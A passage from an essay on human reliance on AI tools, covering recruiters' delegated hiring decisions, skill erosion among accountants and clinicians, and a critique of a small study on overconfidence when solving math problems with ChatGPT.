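People who feel in control may not notice how much of a decision they have handed over. The recruiters insisted that they made the hiring decisions, but AI often wrote the job description, the interview questions and the scoring guide, and then summarised the candidate's answers. One director's team scored candidates with a guide whose seventh item was something they had never asked about, and nobody on the team had noticed that it didn't belong.

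A loss of skill is even easier to overlook while the tool works, as the Finnish accountants found. Some people do sense a change, as the cancer specialists did, but they can't tell from a feeling how large it is.

People can also report losing a skill they still have. One Dutch participant said that ChatGPT made them lazier about writing creatively to people, and a chief executive in the recruiter study no longer wanted to read whole résumés. Both described reluctance, but a reluctant person may still be able to do the task well. Researchers could distinguish reluctance from inability by testing people without AI and paying them for good results.

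In a small study, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and academic staff at a German institute three times over six months, with 21 to 36 people each time. Participants solved four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty and could use ChatGPT. On the hardest problem, 48% of answers were correct, but the share of participants who believed their answer was correct was almost 35 percentage points higher.

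That gap suggests overconfidence, but the two percentages may describe different people. Accuracy was measured across all participants, while only those who had used ChatGPT rated whether its solution was correct. The study provides no evidence of skill erosion. Accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 48% on the hardest, which reflects the problems' difficulty, not a decline over time. The study had no comparison group, and its participants changed between surveys.

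No such comparison exists for the clinicians' fears. Lenharo reports them alongside the fall in unassisted detection among Polish endoscopists, but the clinicians who voiced fears were not the endoscopists whose detection fell. To test whether worry predicts decline, researchers could ask doctors how worried they are about their own skills and then measure their unassisted performance over the next two years. If the worried doctors declined more than the others, hospitals could use a questionnaire to decide whom to test first. If both groups declined equally, a hospital that offered extra practice only to doctors who asked for it would miss most of those who needed it.
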